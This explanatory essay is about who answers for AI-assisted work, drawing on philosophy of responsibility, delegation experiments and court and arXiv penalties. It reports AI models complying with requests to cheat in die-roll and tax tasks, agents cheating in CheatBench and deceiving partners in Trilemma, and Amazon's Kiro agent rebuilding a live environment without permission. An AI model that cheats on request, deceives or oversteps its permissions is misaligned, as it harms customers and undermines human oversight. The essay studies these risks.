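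She might also be to blame for not being able to follow the code, if she let AI do all her work for two years and turned down every chance to practise. But she is less to blame if she couldn't easily tell that she was losing the skill, and the school and university experiments suggest that people often don't notice when they learn less. It is even harder to blame her if her employer rewarded speed.

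### Are these gaps real, and are they bad?

Khomkhunsorn counts Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among the philosophers who think AI creates no responsibility gap. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges those who worry about such gaps to say more about when they occur and why they would be bad.

One argument against responsibility gaps is that if someone was negligent, or worse, in making or using the AI, we can blame that person, and otherwise the harm was an accident, which doesn't call for blame. This can hold even for Sparrow's bombing, which looks like a counterexample because it resembles a crime more than an accident. If the aircraft isn't a moral agent, what it did is closer to an attack by a bear, which can be horrifying without being anyone's wrongdoing.

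This is persuasive when there is one maker and one user, but less so when many people each do something slightly wrong. Suppose the person who requested the payment change described it vaguely, a tester forgot one case, the engineer trusted the tests, and the manager was in a hurry. Each deserves a little blame, but the total may seem far too small for a serious harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies had it long before machine learning. AI makes it more common by adding people and companies to the chain and giving more of them a legitimate excuse.

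Another response is to accept the gaps in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society tolerates this as long as engineers reduce the overall risk, minimise the risk to each person and keep failures as rare as technically feasible. On this view, if AI meets the same standard, occasional harm that is nobody's fault is no worse than such a collapse.

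Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we have settled standards of care for bridges but not for AI, and that leaving experts to set them would be a mistake. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors decide what counts as reasonable medical care. They seem right about the present, but standards can develop. Their objection gives the payments company a reason to help write those standards and to let customers have a say. They also worry that if many people can excuse themselves, fewer will work hard to prevent harm.

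Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that some gaps are welcome. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. Responsibility for such a choice can be a heavy burden, and letting a machine decide might spare people from it. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* includes the view that gaps exist but needn't concern us much among the main positions in the debate. Danaher's argument has some force in a hospital, though patients' families may prefer a doctor who feels the burden. It doesn't apply to payment code that charges customers twice, because that mistake doesn't involve a tragic choice.

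### Accepting responsibility in advance

A company could also avoid a responsibility gap by deciding beforehand who will answer for its AI. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, even without being at fault. At the payments company, the chief technology officer might promise to face the consequences of any serious defect in AI-written code.

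There is precedent for this, as ministers have resigned over failures in their departments that they knew nothing about. The promise also gives the officer a strong reason to take precautions. But it can't make a blameless person blameworthy, so it doesn't disprove the argument for a gap. It does make the gap matter less, because someone has agreed to apologise, put things right and perhaps resign.

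The officer's promise covers accountability better than answerability. The officer can agree to lose their job, but agreeing to explain code they don't understand won't make them able to explain it. They can still explain why the company used code that none of its engineers could follow. "It had worked well in 3,000 similar cases, and we limited the damage it could do" would be a respectable answer, if true.

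In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke rejects Sparrow's conclusion for a different reason. He argues that the military chain of command can distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. A company has a similar hierarchy, which gives a reason to doubt the fifth premise. Whoever chose the AI agent, set the number of reviewers and decided how fast they should work could be responsible too, not just programmers, users and machines. The company as a whole may also be responsible, because it can foresee harm that no single reviewer could, as the calculation about 5,000 changes suggests.

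A company can't feel guilty, and a fine may hurt shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision. If we blame only the company, its managers may have little reason to change. Holding an organisation responsible works best when the particular people whose job was to prevent this kind of failure are held responsible too.

### What would meaningful human control require?

Campaigners and governments began to discuss "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons because they feared that a person who merely pressed a button wouldn't really be in charge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use an account of such control that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. The account sets two conditions, both of which apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and organisations.

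The tracking condition is that the whole arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to relevant facts about the world. One relevant reason here is that customers shouldn't pay twice, so a test, a reviewer, a monitoring program or something else should stop any change that would charge them twice. The process at the first engineer's company responded very well to her manager's wish for speed, but nothing stopped such a change.

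Tracking doesn't require anyone to understand the code. A program that reliably blocks duplicate charges protects customers no matter how hard the rest of the system is to understand.

The tracing condition does require understanding. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using it must know enough about what the system can and can't do. The same person must recognise that others may hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to act on that. Dividing these qualities among several people isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a self-driving car whose designers have the technical ability to avoid accidents but not the motivation, while its drivers have the motivation but not the skill.

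Whether the careful engineer, who couldn't follow the code, can meet this condition depends on what she has to know about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that an explainable algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps, and that knowing a system's limits can sometimes be enough. She might know which kinds of payment code the AI agent gets wrong, how often, and which of its faults the tests tend to miss. Psychiatrists are in a similar position when they prescribe lithium. Nobody fully understands how it works, but trials have established its benefits and dangers.

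So someone who can't follow a piece of work can sometimes meet the tracing condition, but only with good evidence about how the AI performs on work of that kind. Payment companies can get this evidence because double charges soon come to light and staff can count them. It is much harder to get when AI has never done that kind of work before, or when errors take ten years to appear. A new version of the AI may also fail in new ways. If the careful engineer's company kept no records of the AI's performance, she didn't meet the condition, however closely she read.

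She might also owe some people more than a good track record. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a doctor who must answer to patients should understand a diagnostic AI well enough to explain her decision. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks accuracy may be nearly all that matters in diagnosis. But in criminal sentencing, he thinks a defendant should get reasons he can understand from a judge who can be held to account.

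An ordinary bill is more like the diagnosis, since customers mainly want it to be right. But if the company's AI froze someone's account for suspected fraud, "the system is usually accurate" would be a poor reply to an innocent customer who couldn't pay the rent.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the last person who could have intervened is often the easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes the same problem, in which responsibility may fall on the nearest person even if they had little meaningful control.

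In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened and didn't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blaming only the operator is too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the company and the authorities seem to share the moral blame and owe the victim's family an explanation.

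Blaming only the nearest person can be unfair. It is fair to blame a reviewer for missing a fault if she had the time and skill to find it and the authority to stop the release. Suppose the first engineer's manager expected her to approve 40 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Her ten-minute skim then took most of the time she was allowed. She is still partly to blame, because she knew she hadn't read the code properly and could have complained. But if the company only dismissed her, the next reviewer would also have just 12 minutes for each change.

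The manager can deserve a great deal of blame without the engineer deserving any less, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. The idea of a crumple zone shouldn't excuse everyone who is last in the chain. A reviewer who had a free week, knew how to find the fault and spent only ten minutes looking still deserves blame.

### Judgments that nobody owns

All of this assumes that we can tell which decisions the engineer made. Ye argues that this is becoming difficult. AI can shape the goals of a piece of work, the standards for judging it and many small choices along the way, as well as the final text. Ye calls this blending of human and AI contributions "contribution dissolution". It can result in an "unowned judgment", a consequential judgment that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

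Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. One reviewer forms her own opinion and uses AI to improve the wording. Another submits objections that an AI wrote and that he can't evaluate. Only the second has failed at the job. A reviewer can make an AI's criticism his own by assessing it independently and being able to defend it. Ye doesn't think it matters much who thought of it first.

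Suppose the first engineer approved the change with the note "retry logic is safe", which she had copied from an AI summary. The phrase meant that the code wouldn't take a payment twice if the first attempt seemed to fail. By Ye's test, nobody owned that judgment, although her name was next to it.

Everyone relies on some judgments they can't defend themselves, with or without AI. An architect usually can't check a structural engineer's calculations in detail, but can point to the engineer, who can defend them. If the payments engineer relied on an AI summary, and the AI relied on nobody, there may be no person who can defend the judgment. That possibility is probably the best reason for thinking that AI creates a new problem of answerability.

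Not knowing who contributed what is less of a problem for assigning blame than for assigning authorship. We may never know whether the engineer or the AI first thought of skipping a test, but we know who approved the result. People can also be at fault for work they didn't help create, as when a publisher prints a libel. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) argues that neither supplying the first idea nor making the final selection is enough to make someone the author of AI-assisted work. The person's reasons must be able to form and change as the work develops, and must influence its course. By that standard, the payment code may have no human author, but the person who approved it can still be at fault.

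Ye proposes that institutions choose certain judgments for which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. For a payment system, these might include whether it can charge someone twice and whether the company could quickly undo the damage. This requires much less than understanding every line of code. Ye's argument rests on illustrative cases, so we don't yet know how well such checkpoints would work.

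### Verdicts on the two engineers

The table applies these views to the two engineers and their companies. Most of the philosophers wrote about lifts, weapons or cars, so the verdicts are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Engineer who skimmed | Engineer who read for a week | Her company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap (Matthias, Sparrow) | To blame, if a proper reading would have revealed the fault | Not to blame | Not to blame for the fault, but perhaps for hiding known dangers |
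| Fault in earlier decisions (Khomkhunsorn) | To blame for skimming | To blame only if she neglected reasonable precautions | To blame if it used the AI carelessly |
| Tolerable risk (Simpson and Müller) | To blame if she fell below the standard of care | Not to blame | Not to blame if it kept the risk as low as feasible |
| Responsibility accepted in advance (Champagne and Tonkens) | To blame, but a senior officer answers too | A senior officer answers for the harm | Its officer takes the consequences without fault |
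| Chain of command (Schulzke) | Shares responsibility | Has a smaller share | Its managers have a large share |
| Meaningful human control (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) | To blame if she had enough time and authority | Depends on whether she knew the AI's limits and could refuse | To blame if nobody had both the knowledge and the authority |
| Ownership of judgments (Ye) | Endorsed a judgment she couldn't defend | Did the same, unless she said that she couldn't follow the code | Should have given key judgments an owner |

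The views largely agree about the engineer who skimmed, but disagree about the careful engineer and her company. Much of that disagreement is about facts the story leaves out, such as whether the company knew how often its AI made serious mistakes. If everyone took sensible precautions, a philosopher who believes in responsibility gaps and one who doesn't could both accept that the careful engineer is blameless. They would then disagree about whether her customers are still missing something they deserve.

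Ye's view draws attention to another missing fact, which is what she told her manager. Approving a change normally tells colleagues that someone has understood it. If she approved it without comment, she misled them, and she is to blame for that even if she could never have found the fault by reading the code. If she wrote "I can't follow this, and neither can anyone else here," and her manager released it anyway, he decided to take the risk. He would then have to explain to customers why the company ran code that none of its engineers understood.

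## Do people act less responsibly when an AI does the work?

Handing work to a machine may change how people behave. A manager at the payments company might never write a rule that charges customers fees they don't owe, but he might tell an AI agent to collect as much in fees as it can. If the agent then invents some charges, he gets the money without having asked for anything dishonest.

### Ten rolls of a die

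*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each number, such as reporting a 3 whenever the die showed 3. Some chose which of three sets of examples the program would learn from, one with honest reports, one with some inflated reports and one that always reported a six. Others set a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

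| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them without a machine | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those who had the machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they were about as honest as the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

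Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. A rule that turns every 1 into a 6 is obviously a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out the lie and can profit without ever stating it.

This fits the order of the results, but it is an inference from what people did. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and other moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The dial may also exaggerate the dishonesty. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have been honest 14% of the time, close to the actual figure. Most people probably didn't choose at random, but some may have picked a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. They would still have failed to think about what the machine would do, but that is less serious than deliberate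 fraud.

The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% among people who had to spell out every rule, and vagueness can't explain this fall either. Using a machine seems to have made some people more willing to cheat even when they had to say exactly how.

### Asking for a lie in plain words

People now usually instruct AI by typing a request. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a chatbot and a human agent. Participants said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. They didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

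This is a problem for the simplest version of the vagueness theory, because a written instruction can be as vague as a dial setting. Writing the instruction may make people notice what they are asking for. But independent raters judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest, so some people may have hinted at more cheating than they admitted.

The human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many of the 975 human agents refused, even though they could earn up to 50 cents by complying.

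The researchers found a similar difference in a task that resembled paying tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. They wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The AI models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

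I find this more worrying than the result with the dial. A dishonest manager has always needed employees to go along with him, and some would refuse. If AI agents replace those employees, fraud can increase even if managers are no more dishonest than before.

The stakes in these tasks were tiny, and cheating at dice harmed only the researchers, who had budgeted for it. The die-roll task does predict some real misconduct, such as fare-dodging, but a manager who invents fees has far more to gain and could lose his job. He may also leave more evidence by instructing a machine than by speaking privately to an employee.

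Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people acted less selfishly when they delegated in a game about avoiding a loss that threatens a whole group. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, cited in the same paper, people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. The effect probably depends on what the machine makes easier. It made lying easier in the die-roll task, but nobody needs to lie to do well in the group game.

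### Agents in 2026

The models that readily obeyed date from 2023 and 2024. *CheatBench* (2026) tested nine newer agents on tasks that gave them chances to cheat. Telling the agents "Don't cheat!" or instructing them to submit their own work often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. On matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because they found more opportunities.

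Agents can also deceive others to achieve an ordinary goal. In *Trilemma* (2026), pairs of agents had to agree on how to staff some work. Of 135 agents that pursued an assignment they could come into conflict over, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled their partner without saying anything false. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims less often than the open-weight models, which anyone can download.

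These studies tested the agents and not the people who instruct them, so they don't replicate the die-roll experiments. They do suggest that the manager may not need a dial or a hint to profit from cheating. If an agent will sometimes cheat to reach a legitimate target, he only has to avoid asking how it did so. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more to AI. This is plausible, but researchers could test it by repeating the die-roll experiments with current agents and recording whether people look at what the agents did.

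### Signing a text that doesn't feel like yours

People may also take less care over work that doesn't feel like their own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it, and warns that writing tools may speed up writing but weaken this feeling.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one card themselves, edited one written by the AI model GPT-3, chose one from three that GPT-3 had written, and accepted one from GPT-3 as it was. On average, they felt that each of the three AI-written cards belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet when they filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on each card.

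The form partly explains why people didn't credit the AI, so the omission wasn't necessarily dishonest. In a follow-up with 96 people, a menu that included the AI replaced the blank space for the author's name, and 74% credited the AI. Other details of the experiment changed too, so the menu may not account for the whole increase. Still, adding a menu is an easy way to get people to disclose that they used AI.

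In the follow-up, the researchers also told people that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written one of their cards, although GPT-3 had written that one too. They felt less ownership of Sasha's card and were more likely to credit her (82%). Several participants described AI as a tool, like a word processor, and one worried about hurting a human writer's feelings.

A mistake in a postcard has no consequences, and none of the participants had been on the trip they described, so they might take more care over a legal brief. But the experiment shows that a signature is weak evidence that someone regards a text as their own, let alone that they have thought about it.

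Designers can strengthen the feeling of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people can feel more ownership when the software gets them to write longer instructions. It also cites a study in which people felt more ownership when they inserted the AI's suggestions by hand than when the software inserted them. These measures may not make people more careful, since someone can feel ownership of a text without having checked its facts.

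### How observers assign credit and blame

People's conduct also depends on what they expect others to think of them. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2024), 602 people judged an author who had a low, medium or high level of help from a person or an AI in writing a short novel. The amount of help affected how much authorship and responsibility they assigned to the author, but whether the helper was human or AI did not. However, they gave a human helper more credit and responsibility than an AI that did the same work.

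An author who relies heavily on AI seems to lose as much credit as one who relies on a person, but an AI helper gains less of that credit than a human helper would, so some of the responsibility apparently goes to nobody. Participants also thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help, which fits the treatment of Sasha. These attitudes may last, because UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) describes surveys in which views about who authored computer-generated text changed little between 2017/18 and 2024/25.

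*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the result about novels. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a bank team that had made a mistake, such as approving loans that customers couldn't repay. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the scenarios didn't say which member had caused the mistake. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that human.

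How the researchers measured responsibility may explain much of the disagreement. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two teammates, so anything they took from the AI went to the human. With the novel, they could give the AI less responsibility without giving the author more. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that tested it. But when people imagined themselves in the team, they still gave the AI roughly half of the responsibility.

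They were also only imagining a mistake, so they risked nothing by accepting 59 points of responsibility for a fictional loan. A real employee facing dismissal might be much more willing to blame the software.

### When the system shares the decision

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) gave 274 people an actual task with a simulated drone. Participants watched videos of ten delivery flights and had seven seconds to choose a response when something went wrong. An AI greyed out some of the possible actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. It was always right until the last flight, when every action led to a crash.

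People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while people with two felt about as responsible as those with six. A company can therefore remove bad options without making its staff feel less responsible, as long as it leaves them some choice. But the AI improved people's decisions only when it left them a single action, which was also when they felt less responsible.

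The last flight also shows how unreliable the feeling of responsibility is. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible for it. A company could exploit this by giving reviewers a choice that makes no difference, so that they feel responsible for harm they couldn't prevent. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Participants with one option could formally reject it, but people in all groups rejected every action in under 2% of decisions. A code reviewer who can refuse a change, but knows that her manager will release it anyway, is in a similar position.

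Feeling responsible also doesn't guarantee that people will act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility. But those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over, and their sense of being in control had no significant influence on whether they intended to.

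### Designing for responsible use

The simplest lesson from the die-roll experiments is to make people say explicitly what they want the AI to do. The payments company could replace "maximise fee income" with an instruction to collect overdue fees and charge nobody who paid on time. This won't stop someone determined to cheat, since some people in the experiments wrote dishonest rules, but it makes the decision harder to avoid and easier to trace. It also makes AI somewhat less convenient, because people often delegate a task to avoid specifying every step.

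A small experiment gives some support for giving specific instructions. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people tell a computer to move a character in a game. When people chose left or right, they judged that they had caused the movement. When they could only press the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random, they mostly judged that they hadn't. They were correct, which limits what the experiment shows about broad instructions, because a manager who sets a profit target influences the result much more than someone pressing a space bar.

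The experiment also measured people's instinctive sense of control, using their tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. This tendency appeared for the computer's immediate spoken response but not for the movement that followed, even when people had chosen the direction. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on users' instinct and should get them to reflect on their responsibility, but they didn't test a design that does this.

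Companies can also restrict the AI. Köbis and colleagues added three kinds of message to dishonest requests. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about honesty. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, but only when placed at the end of the user's own request. A company could add such a ban automatically, but someone would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

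Letting people choose to do a task themselves may also help, but employers remove that choice when they require staff to use AI. After reporting their rolls or income both themselves and through AI, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

A common proposal is to name one person who decides, but none of these experiments tested it. It could make that person more careful, or it could make everyone else less careful and leave the named person to take the blame. A company could test this by naming a decision-maker for a random half of its projects, planting a few faults in all of them, and comparing how many faults people catch in each half. It should also record who found each fault, because a named person who catches more may be making up for colleagues who have stopped looking.

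## What happens to people who put their name to AI work they did not check?

Courts, publishers and employers already need someone to answer for AI's mistakes, so they can't wait for an experiment on naming one responsible person. Most now hold anyone who signs a piece of work fully responsible for it, whatever tools they used. This rule is easy to apply because a judge doesn't have to work out which sentences came from a chatbot, and nobody can avoid a penalty by blaming one. It will sometimes be unfair to people who had no real chance of finding a mistake, but institutions also hope it will lead people to check their work. Courts have penalised people under the rule for more than three years, so there is now some evidence on whether it makes people check.

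### Invented court cases

The first well-known penalty came in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury lawsuit against an airline. The injured man's lawyers relied on ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found they had acted in bad faith, largely because they defended the cases instead of promptly correcting the mistake.

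Judges have since imposed much harsher penalties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark lawsuit in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and after the court warned him, he cited yet another nonexistent case. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a trial. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client may well have suffered more than the lawyer did.

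Several states can also discipline a lawyer for the same mistake. In the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State of Oklahoma ex rel. OBA v. Reeves* (2026), a lawyer faced disciplinary proceedings after Texas, Tennessee and Alabama had publicly reprimanded or censured him for fake citations in two motions. Georgia's Supreme Court banned a prosecutor after AI-drafted motions in a murder case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). Other people get only a warning or a chance to refile. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that similar errors can lead to very different penalties, which may tempt some people to take the risk.

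### What a signature now certifies

Ray's *State Supreme Court advises caution in use of AI* reports that in March 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court chose not to discourage lawful and ethical use of AI or require anyone to disclose it, but held everyone who files a document responsible for its content and accuracy. Other American courts have adopted similar rules.

| Court | In force from | What people filing documents must do |
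|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | February 2026 | Have a person responsible for the document verify whatever AI wrote or changed |
| New York state courts | June 2026 | Check that the document contains no invented cases, statutes or other material |
| Florida state courts | June 2026 | Vouch, by signing, that the legal authorities exist and that the citations are accurate |
| Federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit | January 2027 | Certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation |

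Lawyers already had most of these duties. In the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026), the presiding judge writes that a lawyer's signature has always certified that the citations and quotations are correct. Mondaq's *New York’s Part 161* likewise describes the New York rule as a clarification. The Florida rule also covers people who represent themselves. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026), the state's Supreme Court wanted the rule to replace differing local orders, many of which required people to disclose their use of AI.

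It makes sense to stop asking for disclosure of AI use, because disclosure doesn't tell a judge whether anyone checked the document. It is also becoming less informative as AI use becomes common. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. Some judges still want disclosure, including those of a county court near Atlanta.

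The new rules also set penalties. From 2027, the 10th Circuit may fine a party, strike out a document or dismiss an appeal, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Both that court and Oklahoma's criminal appeals court may also refuse to consider the argument that a false citation was supposed to support. In a criminal appeal, this could leave someone in prison because their lawyer didn't check a reference. A fine or suspension for the lawyer would instead punish the person responsible for the mistake.

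### arXiv's one-year ban

Scientists use the website arXiv to share papers before peer review. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI wrote. His examples, which 404 Media quotes, include made-up references, a chatbot's offer to make further changes, and a note to replace the numbers in a table with real ones.

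One offence is enough for a one-year ban from arXiv. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator must first flag the evidence, and a section chair must independently confirm it. Maruccia (2026) reports that authors can appeal before the ban becomes final. After the year is over, they can post a paper on arXiv only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted it. Dietterich gave no end date for this requirement. It may hurt authors more than the ban itself in fields where researchers read new work on arXiv months before it appears in a journal.

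Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) collects some of the objections. Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI, thinks it absurd to impose a lasting penalty for a single careless slip, such as leaving a prompt in a long paper. The economist James Miller asks what happens if a citation is in a language one author can't read, or concerns technical material only a co-author understands.

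The political scientist Gehlbach replies that a name on a paper should always have meant that its owner had verified every claim, number and proof, including those that a co-author or student contributed. On this view, an AI's work deserves the same scrutiny as a human collaborator's. The standard is admirable, but a surgeon and a statistician often write a paper together because neither can check everything in it. Miller's objection is therefore a good one when the question is whether a source supports a claim, but a poor excuse for citing a source that doesn't exist, because anyone can search for a title in any language.

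The high standard of evidence protects innocent authors, but it also lets through anyone who deletes the chatbot's comments. Critics in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban. The number of submissions makes enforcement harder. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions a researcher who produced a fake paper in 54 seconds about an experiment he had never done. Gault (2026) reports that by October, submissions to arXiv had doubled in two years and its volunteer moderators were struggling to keep up. arXiv now limits each author to two new papers a month, but it still received 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Careful researchers may be writing more papers too, so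 the increase doesn't mean the ban has failed.

### Refunds from consultants and companies

Clients can ask for their money back when a consultant hands over unchecked work. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report, on software that automates penalties for welfare recipients, contained references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a court judgment. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes similar problems at one of Deloitte's main competitors.

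A refund is a mild penalty for a large firm. It also covers only the price of the report, and a client who makes a bad decision after reading it may lose far more.

A company can also be held liable when its AI misleads a customer. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) recall that Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, the wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani note that his case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal ready to hear it.

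### Where software developers want a person to decide

Software companies rarely publish the penalties they give their staff, but surveys give good evidence about where developers want to keep responsibility. For *What Should I Do?* (2026), Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues asked 860 developers at Microsoft in 2025 where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, 258 other developers (217 at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and 41 at the drug company Pfizer) rated the guidelines for the kinds of work they did. The table gives the percentage who wanted to adopt each of the main limits on AI, leaving out those who were unsure.

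| What AI should not do | Wanted to adopt |
|---|---|
| Change live systems, critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own | 86% |
| Make or finalise decisions critical to security or performance | 84% |
| Make or finalise important decisions about design and planning | 84% |
| Contact stakeholders or decide how to respond to an emergency on its own | 84% |
| Certify the quality of its own work | 83% |

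Developers said that in emergencies a particular person should be accountable for the decisions and for any messages sent in that person's name. They disagreed more about labelling AI-written code. Some thought labels would help reviewers, but one worried that they would let people say "not my fault, AI wrote that!"

Only about 8% of the Microsoft developers invited to rate the guidelines responded, and those who care about responsible use were probably more likely to do so. The ratings also record what developers want to do, which may differ from what they do on a busy day. Several developers doubted that people could keep up with the amount of code to review. Some already have a second AI review the code before a person sees it, but Choudhuri and colleagues leave open whether that will be enough.

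An outage at Amazon shows why developers want a person to approve changes to live systems. Medsker and Virmani recount that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. It deleted and rebuilt the whole live environment without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate.

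Medsker and Virmani object that no person could have stopped the agent in time. That is true of the moment when it acted, but someone could have restricted its permissions beforehand, so Amazon's explanation has some merit but is incomplete. Amazon required two people to approve such changes by human engineers and hadn't extended this requirement to AI agents. That was the company's omission, and correcting the engineer's permissions wouldn't have fixed it for anyone else.

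### Do penalties reduce fake citations?

The $5,000 fine in *Mata* made headlines around the world, but hundreds of people filed fake citations afterwards. Charlotin counted 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, according to Legal Reader, more than the 526 in all of 2025. By late November, he had found 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the number per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet.

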